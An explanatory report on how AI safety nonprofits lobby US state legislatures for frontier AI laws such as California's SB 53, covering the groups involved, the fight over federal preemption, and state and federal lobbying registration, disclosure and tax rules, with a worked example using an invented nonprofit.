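# State lobbying by AI safety nonprofits and the movement of staff between government and advocacy

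## Who are the AI safety groups that lobby, and why do they work in state capitols?

AI safety nonprofits want governments to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. Since 2024, several of these groups have asked US state legislatures for binding rules, mostly through frontier AI bills. These bills require developers of the most capable models to, for example, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, but Congress has not. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws.

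### Lobbying, registration and the revolving door

Lobbying is the attempt to influence what lawmakers or officials decide, usually by talking to them or their staff, and it can include helping to write the law. SB 1047, the first big frontier AI bill, came about partly in this way. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, had put out an "intent bill", which set out aims and left the detail for later, and he wanted outside help to turn it into full legislation. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener contacted the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI), which added technical detail to his aims. Calvin said Wiener stayed closely involved in the drafting, though a lobbyist would probably say that about a friendly senator even if it weren't true.

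In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it and works for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is the "author." Elsewhere, including in New York, "sponsor" usually means the legislator.

A lobbying registration is a filing that identifies who is lobbying a government and on whose behalf. Economic Security Project Action's *Lobbying Registration* with Congress, effective 30 November 2020, is typical. It lists a New York address, a contact person and a one-line description of the group's business. States have their own forms and set their own thresholds for who must file.

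The revolving door is the movement of people between public office or government staff jobs and organisations that try to influence government. Seve Christian worked in California's legislature for seven years and was the lead staffer on SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed a year after SB 1047 failed. Christian is now Director of California Policy at Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

### The groups

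Six organisations come up again and again in this work. One of them has closed, and one is not really an AI safety group.

| Group | Founding year | Legal form | Base | Where it lobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | Washington, D.C. | Congress; California, New York, Illinois and other states |
| Secure AI Project | About 2024 | 501(c)(4) | San Francisco | California, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah |
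| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | San Francisco | Congress; California |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Washington, D.C. | Congress; a state branch since September 2026 |
| Economic Security California Action | 2018 (national parent) | 501(c)(4) (national parent) | California; parent in New York | California |
| Center for AI Policy | Closed by September 2025 | 501(c)(4) | Washington, D.C. | Congress |

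Under US tax law, a 501(c)(4) social welfare group may lobby without limit, while a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits.

Of these groups, Encode has the widest reach in the states. Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, while she was in high school. Congress.wiki's profile *Encode AI Corporation*, which draws on federal lobbying filings, lists its tax status and its base in Washington. Encode says it formally sponsored SB 53, helped pass the New York and Illinois laws, and worked on federal measures, including a provision on AI in nuclear weapons launch.

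The Secure AI Project is newer. Nick Beckstead wrote on his page *About Me* (2025) that he had "recently founded" it, after working as Policy Lead at the Center for AI Safety. The founding year is an inference, because the financial data in Siviq's nonprofit profile *Secure AI Project* date from 2024. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that the project and Encode were running coordinated campaigns in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The title shows the article's slant, but the article cites public records for the campaigns.

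The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's stated purpose is to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against national security threats. Its priorities include chip manufacturing and the security of computing hardware, which are mostly federal matters. It had two employees and about $719,000 in revenue in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Despite its small size, it backed SB 1047 the following year.

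ARI was also founded in 2023, and its president is Brad Carson, a former congressman. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* describes the group's focus as bipartisan support for AI safety legislation in Congress.

Unlike the other groups, Economic Security California Action does not focus mainly on AI. It belongs to a national network, Economic Security Project Action, whose main causes are guaranteed income, tax credits and limits on corporate power. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*, a profile on a conservative site, dates the network's founding to 2018. Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* treats AI as one of several markets that large firms might capture. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, part of a database of California legislative records, lists 30 positions on bills, including bills on surveillance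 pricing, corporate tax and bank regulation. CalCompute, a public computing service that SB 53 sets up alongside its safety rules, seems to have drawn the group to that bill. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), its director, Teri Olle, praises both the safety rules and CalCompute but says more about CalCompute.

These groups can be hard to look up in public records because their names are used inconsistently. Encode appears as "Encode Justice" in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. Olle's group calls its partner the "Safe AI Project" in one paragraph of its press release and the "Secure AI Project" in another. CalMatters links six other names to Economic Security Project Action. It says government sources share no standard name or identifier for an organisation, so its staff have to judge which entries belong together.

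The Center for AI Policy focused on Congress. It reasoned that a federal win would last, because Congress can overrule state legislatures and very rarely repeals its own laws. It closed before it got one. The post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, attributes the closure to hiring mistakes and to funders setting the bar for advocacy too high and preferring to pay for research. The closure is therefore little evidence about whether focusing on Congress was a mistake. However, the groups that worked in the states can point to laws that passed.

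### How the work moved to the states

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first state or national bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Its supporters argued that California should act if Congress would not. The bill would have made developers liable for "critical harms", required them to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, and made cloud companies monitor what their customers were training. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

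The next round of bills required less of developers. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar transparency duties and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *AI Washington Report* (2026), from the US law firm Mintz, notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models.

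CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by a Washington think tank, concludes that the most demanding proposals failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. That fits California and New York, and it suggests that the nonprofits did not dictate terms there. Anthropic, a frontier developer that SB 53 would regulate, supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The history of the audit requirement is more encouraging for the groups. According to CSIS, legislators put outside evaluation into both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but removed it before the final versions. Illinois then passed it as a binding requirement. A group that works in several legislatures can lose a clause like that in two states and still get it into law in a third.

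A state law can also matter well beyond the state. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer thought state rules might become de facto national standards if Congress did nothing, because the states involved are so large. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by OpenAI, one of the regulated companies, already treats the core of the three laws as a national standard that arrived through "reverse federalism", with the states going first. The company endorses what it considers the essentials and warns of "policy creep" if states keep adding to them.

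Legislators also coordinate across states. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic lawmakers share bill language and discuss industry pressure. In September 2026 Scott Wiener's office published a letter from the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, jointly calling on the leading AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development. This sort of network presumably helps small nonprofits a great deal, since text that works in one capitol can be reused in another with little extra effort.

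AI safety groups have had little to lobby for in Washington. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, is the weak point of any state strategy. It has kept the groups busy in Washington even when they had no federal bill of their own to push. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Encode says it built and still runs the coalition behind this defeat. That may well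 be true, but the margin suggests the moratorium had many other opponents.

Supporters of preemption then turned to the annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans among the signers of a second letter. That list was longer than the first and much less evenly split between the parties.

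In December 2025 President Trump took another route and issued an executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The order does not seem to have deterred many legislators. Six months later, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more.

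The current preemption bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their earlier discussion draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Critics called the draft too broad, and the sponsors narrowed it. The bill would now bar states from placing "substantive obligations" on model developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. This is a real concession to most people who care about state AI law, because rules on chatbots or hiring software would survive. But the bill still targets the three subjects central to what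 the AI safety nonprofits won in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield.

### ARI's state branch and the size of the field

ARI announced a state-level branch in September 2026. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, Rocco writes that the group plans to add a dozen staff in regional teams to follow bills, advise lawmakers and advocate in all 50 states. Carson's stated reason is that industry is "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states, so they "can no longer be treated as a secondary front". He also wants to help friendly legislators get ahead of industry campaigns and write constitutionally sound laws, and to show that his side is a serious player wherever decisions are made.

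Axios reported that AI super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections, were putting record sums into defeating state candidates who favour tougher rules. But PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* describes a balance that has begun to shift, with advocacy groups now able to pay for a sustained presence in statehouses. ARI has yet to fill its planned team of a dozen. It opened two positions in the week of the announcement and promised the rest over the following months. The full team would have about one person for every four states, and its brief covers workers, children and families as well as frontier risks.

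Nikola Jurkovic estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. Moses (2026) reports the figure, with some surprise and without a breakdown, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post of 17 November. He names only two groups, Encode and Fathom (a nonprofit that works on trust in AI), and says there must be others he has missed.

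The estimate of fifteen people is at least plausible. Encode's staff page lists ten people, seven of them in Washington and one, Christian, in Sacramento. Economic Security Project's California page lists one legislative advocate, who also handles all of the group's other causes. The total depends heavily on who is counted, and on whether, for example, a Washington lawyer who edits a California bill for a month counts as a twelfth of a person. It is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

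Jurkovic expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and he wants more people to lobby California for a law or executive order that slows or pauses development within 6 to 12 months. The legislative calendar makes that difficult. As Moses points out, a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, and one that has to take effect sooner needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

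## When must a nonprofit register to lobby a state legislature, and what must it report?

California law doesn't require everyone who works on AI safety legislation to register as a lobbyist, so registrations may not show whether fifteen people really do this work there. Depending on the state, whether someone must register may depend on how much they earn from lobbying, how many hours they spend on it, or just whether they speak to a legislator on someone else's behalf. People who do most of their policy work at a desk often never have to register.

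### Pay, time and contact

In California, employees who lobby only for their own employer become lobbyists once they spend at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with officials, according to the *Lobbying Manual* of the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's political ethics regulator. The threshold for contract lobbyists, who work for outside clients, is $2,000 in pay in a calendar month, and the commission's *Definition of Lobbyist* ties that pay to direct communication too. Reading a bill or drafting amendments at a desk does not count as direct communication.

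Alliance for Justice (2023), a legal group that advises nonprofits, puts a third of a full-time job at about 45 hours a month. That figure is cautious, since the commission uses a 175-hour month in one of its examples, and a third of that is 58 hours. Either figure works out to roughly two to three hours of talking every working day. A small nonprofit's policy staff probably seldom reach that, and a group could have several people working full time on one bill without any of them legally counting as a lobbyist.

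Nebraska bases its registration requirement on contact. The Nebraska Accountability and Disclosure Commission's *Lobbying Guide* (1985, last revised August 2023) says that anyone who promotes or opposes legislation on behalf of another person or organisation must register before starting, whether or not they are paid. People who lobby only for themselves do not have to register.

There are two large exemptions. People who only testify at committee hearings do not have to register if they tell the committee whom they represent. People who only write letters to legislators or give them written material do not have to register either.

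In its Nebraska guidance, Alliance for Justice (2023) thinks that organisations that lobby only occasionally should not have to register. But the commission's guide limits this kind of exemption to employees of political subdivisions, such as cities and school districts, so a careful nonprofit would register even if it lobbies only once or twice a year.

The two states' lobbying rules also cover different officials. Nebraska's cover the Legislature and the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill, but not the rules that agencies write afterwards. California's cover agencies too. If a frontier AI law leaves the details to an agency, a group's lobbying on those details could therefore appear in California's records but not in Nebraska's.

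### The California forms

California has separate forms for registering and for reporting, and different ones for the lobbyist, the lobbying firm and the organisation that pays.

| Form | Purpose | Who files it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 | Registration | Lobbying firm | Within 10 days of qualifying |
| 603 | Registration | Employer with an in-house lobbyist | Within 10 days of qualifying |
| 604 | Certification | Each individual lobbyist | With the firm's or employer's registration |
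| 615 | Quarterly report | Each individual lobbyist | Attached to Form 625 or 635 |
| 625 | Quarterly report | Lobbying firm | One month after the quarter ends |
| 635 | Quarterly report | Lobbyist employer, including a firm's client | One month after the quarter ends |
| 645 | Quarterly report | A group with no lobbyist or firm that spends $5,000 or more in the quarter | One month after the quarter ends |

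The state charges $50 a year to register each lobbyist, according to the copy of the Government Code on Legalfina, a legal reference site. Each lobbyist supplies a photograph and takes an ethics course. An employer's registration describes the employer's nature and interests and lists the agencies it wants to influence. Everyone renews between 1 November and 31 December of even-numbered years. Firms and employers have 20 days to report most changes, but a firm must add a new client to its registration before lobbying for them.

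In California, the term "lobbyist employer" includes organisations that contract with a lobbying firm, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* column. However, an employer has to register only if it has a lobbyist on its own staff. An organisation that hires a firm and has no in-house lobbyist must keep records and file Form 635 every quarter. The California Secretary of State calls this kind of filer a "nonregistered lobbyist employer".

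An AI safety nonprofit with no registration of its own may still have lobbied through a firm it paid throughout the session. Researchers can check the group's own Form 635 and the client lists in lobbying firms' registrations and Form 625 reports.

A group that has neither a lobbyist nor a lobbying firm may still have to report. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a chapter of its manual for filers, gives the example of a health care alliance that spends $7,500 on newspaper advertisements urging voters to call their legislators about a bill. The alliance must file Form 645 for that quarter. If the advertisements had cost $4,000 and the alliance had spent nothing else on lobbying, it would not have had to file.

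### What a California report contains

The commission's manual includes completed sample forms for a fictional trade group, the California Care Providers' Association. On its Form 635, the association reports a total of $116,557 for the quarter, made up of $62,021 for its in-house lobbyists, $9,000 for an outside firm, $12,617 for "activity expenses" (mostly things that benefit officials, such as meals) and $32,919 for everything else. It lists five bills and one regulation.

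These are the bills the filer "actively lobbied", meaning someone from the organisation or its firm communicated directly with an official about them, or had instructions to. The filer does not list bills it only monitored. The sample forms include bill numbers but not positions, so they don't show whether the association supported or opposed any of the five.

The reports give far more detail about gifts. One of the association's lobbyists reports a get-well basket for a senator's daughter, with the date, the florist's address and the price of $9.50, but the reports don't show which side the association was on. These laws grew out of worries about corruption, and gifts are more relevant to that than the association's position.

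The "everything else" line is the most useful for studying advocacy groups. It covers overhead, support for lobbyists, research, polling, advertising and campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. A nonprofit lists the payee's name and a code for the main purpose of payments of $2,500 or more on an attachment, Form 640.

It also includes part of the pay of non-lobbyist staff who spend at least 10 per cent of their working time in a month on lobbying. Research and help for a lobbyist count towards this 10 per cent, as do preparing testimony, travelling to the hearing and waiting to speak. If an employee spends less time than that, the group reports none of their pay. Alliance for Justice recommends that nonprofits keep everyone under 10 per cent if they can, because it makes the paperwork much simpler. The advice is sensible, and it also means that a group that follows it can spread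 a fair amount of work across its staff without reporting any of their pay.

### Nebraska's forms

In Nebraska, the lobbyist registers, filing a separate application (Form A) for each principal, the state's term for the organisation being represented. The fee is $300 for a paid lobbyist and $15 for an unpaid one, according to the Nebraska Accountability and Disclosure Commission's *Who must register as a lobbyist or a principal?*. Every registration expires on 31 December.

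In Nebraska, a lobbyist's registration application must include the lobbyist's pay, the matters on which they expect to lobby, and the names of the principal's officers, according to the registration section reproduced in the Nebraska Legislature's proposed *Amendments to LB1096* (2026). Lobbyists must also name any state official, or member of an official's staff or immediate family, whom they employ.

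After that, the lobbyist files Form B and the principal files Form C within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Both forms show money by category, including lobbyists' pay, entertainment, travel and gifts, but not which bills the money was for. A filer must also submit a special report for any month of the session in which it receives or spends more than $5,000, though fees the lobbyist already disclosed when registering don't trigger this requirement.

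Within 45 days of the end of the session, each Nebraska lobbyist must file a Statement of Activity (Form D) for each principal, listing by number every bill they acted on and the position they took. In 2026 the Legislature adjourned on 17 April, and *Nebraska Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a post by the compliance firm State and Federal Communications, gives the deadline as 1 June. Nebraska's record is better than California's at showing who supported which bills, but nobody can use Form D to find out who is lobbying for a bill while the Legislature is still considering it.

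California's reports are not much timelier. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, but payments from July to September did not have to be reported until 31 October.

### Five states and Congress compared

The Nebraska Legislature's *Review of the Occupational Regulation of Lobbyists* (2025), a committee report, lists New York among eleven states that exempt even paid lobbyists below a monetary threshold. It describes the federal rules as conceptually similar to Nebraska's, which is fair for the reports lobbyists must file, but the federal test for who counts as a lobbyist is quite different. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months.

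| Where | What triggers registration | Who files | How often | How bills appear | Is pay disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A third of paid time in a month (staff), or $2,000 in a month (contract lobbyist) | Lobbyist, firm and employer; a firm's client reports without registering | Quarterly | By number, without positions | Yes, with in-house pay as one total |
| New York | More than $5,000 a year in pay and expenses | Lobbyist and client | Every two months (lobbyist); twice a year (client) | By number | Yes |
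| Nebraska | Any lobbying for another, paid or unpaid | Lobbyist registers; lobbyist and principal report | Quarterly, plus a statement after the session | By number, with positions, after the session | Yes |
| Utah | Paid lobbying; the lobbyist needs a licence first | Lobbyist, and a principal that spends money on officials | Quarterly, if there is spending to report | Only where linked to spending on officials | No |
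| Tennessee | Paid lobbying | Lobbyist and employer register; employer reports spending | Twice a year | Broad subjects | Yes, as a range |
| Congress | More than one contact and 20% of time, above a spending threshold | Lobbying firm, or employer with in-house lobbyists | Quarterly | By number, without positions | Yes, as a rounded total |

The New York, Utah, Tennessee and federal rows only outline each law. States revise these rules often, so a group about to file should check them with the regulator.

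These differences make it risky to compare a group's spending across states. If a nonprofit paid a lobbyist the same fee in Nebraska and Utah, the amount would appear in Nebraska's filings but perhaps not in Utah's. Adding up the filings would then make the group look more active in Nebraska, even though it spent the same amount in both states.

Federal law also exempts some small groups from registering. Since 2025, an organisation with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside firm, the limit is $3,500 a quarter in lobbying income from each client. A nonprofit with one junior employee in Washington could stay below its limit for a long time.

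### What happens when a filing is late

Fines for late reports are usually small. In one quarter of 2026, California's Fair Political Practices Commission approved fines of $300, $320 and $425 against three lobbyist employers, each for one late report. Two of the three had registered for the 2019–2020 session, so the state seems to have taken more than five years to penalise them. Audits may worry a nonprofit more than fines, since the state must audit a random 25 per cent of registered lobbying organisations in each cycle, according to Alliance for Justice.

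According to Nebraska's committee report, lobbyists filed late 347 times over five years, and the state assessed $83,400 in fees, about $240 each time. It then waived $54,150, or 65 per cent, leaving about $84 per late filing, much less than it now costs to register one paid lobbyist. The state had 464 registered lobbyists when the commission answered the committee's survey, so late filing was fairly common.

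The Nebraska Legislature's *LB1075* (2026) doubles the late fee for quarterly and activity statements to $50 a day, up to $1,500 per statement. For the special monthly reports, the fee is now $200 a day for the first ten days, and after that it grows with the amount the filer failed to report. The Nebraska Accountability and Disclosure Commission applies the new fees to anything due on or after 18 July 2026, and it now charges principals as well as lobbyists. Before that date, a nonprofit that filed its own Form C late apparently owed no late fee.

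The commission can still reduce a fee for a filer who did not mean to be late, had a clean record for two years and handled less than $5,000 in the period. Small nonprofits are the most likely to qualify.

### Where to find the filings

Nebraska takes all its lobbying filings electronically and keeps them in one public system on the Legislature's website. California's equivalent, Cal-Access, dates from 2000. The California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System Project (CARS) Updates* describes it as a patchwork of applications in obsolete programming languages, with limited search and reporting.

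In 2016 Governor Jerry Brown signed a bill to replace California's campaign website within three years. Lathan (2026), in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*, puts the projected cost at $92 million. In 2026 the Secretary of State's office sought another $11.8 million and promised a launch on 16 November. Shortly before that date, the office moved the launch to 16 February 2027 and blamed unfinished software. The old system stays in use until then.

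The replacement for CAL-ACCESS should make groups easier to find. According to the California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates*, a searchable directory will replace a PDF with thousands of entries, lobbyists will be able to register online themselves instead of passing paper forms through their employer, and the office will carry over past filings. The new system may not help with groups that appear under several names.

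Because of the delay, registrations for the 2027–2028 session, which are due for renewal by 31 December 2026, will go through the old paper process. The Secretary of State says a renewal submitted by the deadline could take several weeks to show as active. An AI safety group that seems to have dropped its registration in January 2027 may just be waiting for its renewal to be processed.

### A worked example

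Suppose an invented nonprofit, the Model Safety League, wants a frontier AI bill to pass. It has one employee, who earns $7,000 for a 175-hour month. In March she testifies for the bill at two committee hearings. Each takes 12 hours of her time, nearly all of it preparation, travel and waiting. The League also pays a contract lobbying firm $5,000 a month from January to March.

In California, the employee spends far less than the 58 hours in direct communication that would make her a lobbyist, so the League has no one to register. The firm, however, must register. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Definition of Lobbying Firm; Individual Contract Lobbyist*, a business is a lobbying firm if it receives at least $5,000 a quarter and anyone there communicates directly with officials for a client. The League alone pays the firm three times that amount.

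The employee's 24 hours do count towards the 10 per cent test and exceed its 17.5-hour threshold. The League therefore reports 24/175 of her March salary, or $960. Because this is less than $2,500, the League includes it in a lump sum without naming her. Excluding travel and overhead, the League's total for the quarter is $15,960.

In Nebraska, the employee can testify without registering as long as she tells the committee that she represents the League. The contract lobbyist must register before lobbying. No special monthly report is due, because the $5,000 fee does not exceed the $5,000 threshold and, in any case, the lobbyist has disclosed it.

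| | California | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| Before lobbying starts | Firm adds the League to its registration (Form 601), with the League's signed authorisation | Contract lobbyist files Form A for the League and pays $300 |
| Employee | Does not register | Does not register |
| Lobbyist's or firm's quarterly report | Form 625, with the lobbyist's Form 615: $15,000 received | Form B: $15,000 received |
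| League's quarterly report | Form 635, with Form 640: $15,960 paid | Form C: $15,000 paid |
| The bill | Number, on Forms 625 and 635 | Number and position, on Form D after the session |

Small changes in what the employee does can change whether she must register and whether her work is reported. If she testifies only once in California, she spends 12 hours, or 7 per cent of her month, and her work no longer appears in the lobbying reports. If she goes from a hearing in Nebraska to a senator's office and asks for a vote, she has lobbied and should have registered first. The same conversation in Sacramento would add a few minutes to a monthly total still far below the threshold.

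Nebraska may also require the League to name a donor. If someone gives it $15,000 specifically to pay for the lobbyist, Form C must include the donor's name and address, because the state requires this for anyone who provides more than $100 for lobbying. A donor who gives the same amount for the League's general work is not named on the form. LB1075 complicates this because it bars state bodies from collecting the identity of donors to tax-exempt organisations except in connection with an alleged violation. The provision is in a section about investigations and probably applies only to them, but its wording is broad enough for a group to argue that it applies more widely.

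### What the filings leave out

Volunteers are the most obvious omission. California defines lobbyists by pay, so an unpaid student or retired engineer does not count as one, even after spending every week in the Capitol. Nebraska requires unpaid lobbyists to register, but not citizens who speak for themselves. The omission of volunteers probably matters more for AI safety than for most causes, because some of its advocates are volunteers or researchers with other jobs.

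Much of the work of writing a bill also goes unreported. Wiener's office asked outside groups for the technical detail of SB 1047, and the people who supplied it could have spent days on the text. Under California's rules, their pay is reportable only if they spent at least 10 per cent of the month on lobbying work and their organisation either was already a lobbyist employer or spent $5,000 in the quarter.

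Nebraska's exemption for written material goes further. As the guide is worded, a group could draft a frontier AI bill and email it to every senator without anyone having to register. This is a large gap for nonprofits that take a text that worked in one state and offer it to the next.

Reporting rules for polling and advertising vary by state. California's rules cover both when a group uses them to influence legislation, but the filer gives each payment a single code based on its main purpose. In one of the commission's examples, an employer pays an advertising firm $100,000, including $10,000 for strategy and advocacy, and reports the full amount as advertising. Nebraska has no category for either polling or advertising. A principal that counts a poll as a lobbying cost would presumably report it under "miscellaneous", which shows readers only a dollar amount. An advertisement about the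 dangers of AI may not count as lobbying in either state if it mentions no bill and asks nobody to call a legislator.

A nonprofit can also fund a lobbying campaign through another organisation. In California, a formal lobbying coalition lists its members and what each one paid. Ordinary dues to a genuine membership association are exempt, even if the association lobbies.

Finally, the reports do not show what a group spent on a particular bill. In the commission's sample Form 625, the Care Providers' Association pays its firm $9,000 and the firm lists three bills, AB 12, AB 58 and AB 268. The association may have spent $3,000 on each, or nearly everything on one. The same firm has another client that paid $10,000 and also lobbied on AB 268, and the form does not show whether the two clients were on the same side. This hardly matters for a nonprofit that works on a single AI bill, but Economic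 Security California Action, which has many other causes, could report the same quarterly total whether it spent nearly all of the money on SB 53 or almost none.

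## How much may a charity lobby, and can its donors be traced?

Federal tax law determines how much a group may lobby, while state lobbying laws determine what it must report. A 501(c)(3) charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying, but its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Donors to a 501(c)(4), which has no such limits, get no deduction.

### Two tests for charities

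By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but no statute or regulation puts a number on "substantial". The IRS, the federal tax agency, considers all the facts of each case, including the money spent and the hours worked by paid staff and volunteers. People often use 5 per cent of an organisation's "time and effort" as a rough limit, a figure that Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) traces to a federal court decision from the 1950s.

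A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. It then owes tax on all its income and a penalty of 5 per cent of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who approved the spending, knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption, can personally owe another 5 per cent.

Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a limit in dollars instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. A charity does this by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations cannot use this option. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

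| Charity's annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Limit at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $175,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $225,000 |
| Above $1.5 million | 5% | $1 million, reached at $17 million |

"Annual spending" here covers nearly everything a charity pays for, except investment management, unrelated businesses and some fundraising costs, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*.

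A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying limit on "grassroots" lobbying, which means appeals to the general public to influence legislation (Political Law Briefing, 2026). An example is a mass text asking voters to call their senator about a bill. If a charity asks its own members to call, that counts as direct lobbying and the quarter limit does not apply.

For a charity that spends $3 million a year, the first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000 of lobbying. The charity may also spend 5 per cent of the remaining $1.5 million, or $75,000. Its limit is therefore $300,000, of which up to $75,000 may go to appeals to the public. If it spends nothing on those, it can use the full $300,000 for direct lobbying.

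The $300,000 is 10 per cent of the charity's budget, twice the share under the 5 per cent rule of thumb, but it would pay for little lobbying across several states. At the $5,000 a month that the invented Model Safety League paid its lobbying firm, it would hire one firm in each of five states for a year and leave nothing for lobbying by the charity's own staff.

The dollar scale lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity that spends $20 million a year may use 5 per cent of that on lobbying, and the share keeps falling as budgets grow. A very large charity might be able to lobby more under the vague test if it were willing to rely on the old case.

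The 501(h) limits also suit AI safety groups that rely on volunteers. *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), a law review article, points out that these limits are expressed only in dollars. A volunteer's afternoon of lobbying at the Capitol counts towards the "substantial part" test but not towards a 501(h) limit, except for any expenses the charity pays.

A charity that goes over its 501(h) limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. It loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150 per cent of its total limit for those years. A Treasury regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the example of a charity that could spend $355,000 over four years and spent $420,000. It went over its limit in three of those years, by $65,000 in all, so it owes $16,250 in tax. It keeps its exemption because its spending was below $532,500, which is 150 per cent of its four-year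 limit.

Charities can also do a lot of advocacy that is not lobbying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research and PauseAI as 501(c)(3) advocacy organisations. A charity can spend as much as it likes on warning the public that advanced AI is dangerous, but if it asks the public to tell their legislators to pass SB 53, the cost counts towards its lobbying limit.

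### Why groups add a 501(c)(4) arm

Advocates for many causes pair a charity with a 501(c)(4) organisation. The charity raises tax-deductible donations and pays for research and public education, while the 501(c)(4) does the lobbying that would take the charity over its limit.

A charity is also easier for foundations to fund than a 501(c)(4). A private foundation owes a special tax if it pays for lobbying, and when it gives to a group that is not a charity, it has to monitor how the group uses the money. A 501(c)(4) that wants money for lobbying therefore depends mostly on individuals and companies, who cannot deduct what they give.

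The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are one such pair. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its main 2024 round it recommended $1,146,000 for the charity and $1,621,000 for the Action Fund, and a separate committee recommended another $1 million for the Action Fund that year. The Action Fund's share was more than three and a half times its 2023 revenue.

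The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that charities may not support or oppose candidates, but other kinds of tax-exempt group may. A 501(c)(4) may take part in elections as long as this is not its main activity, though it may owe tax on some of the spending.

Whether a 501(c)(4) can give money directly to a candidate depends on the office. Federal law bars corporations, including nonprofit ones, from giving to candidates for Congress, but a 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC instead. Some states have similar bans. Others, including Utah, don't, so Encode could donate $10,000 to a Utah legislator's campaign.

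### State lobbying in federal totals

Tax law also makes federal lobbying reports harder to interpret. The Lobbying Disclosure Act lets many organisations with in-house lobbyists report their quarterly total under the tax code's definition of lobbying, so that nonprofits don't have to keep two sets of accounts. That definition includes lobbying of state legislatures, so the total a group reports to Congress may include money it spent lobbying California's legislature.

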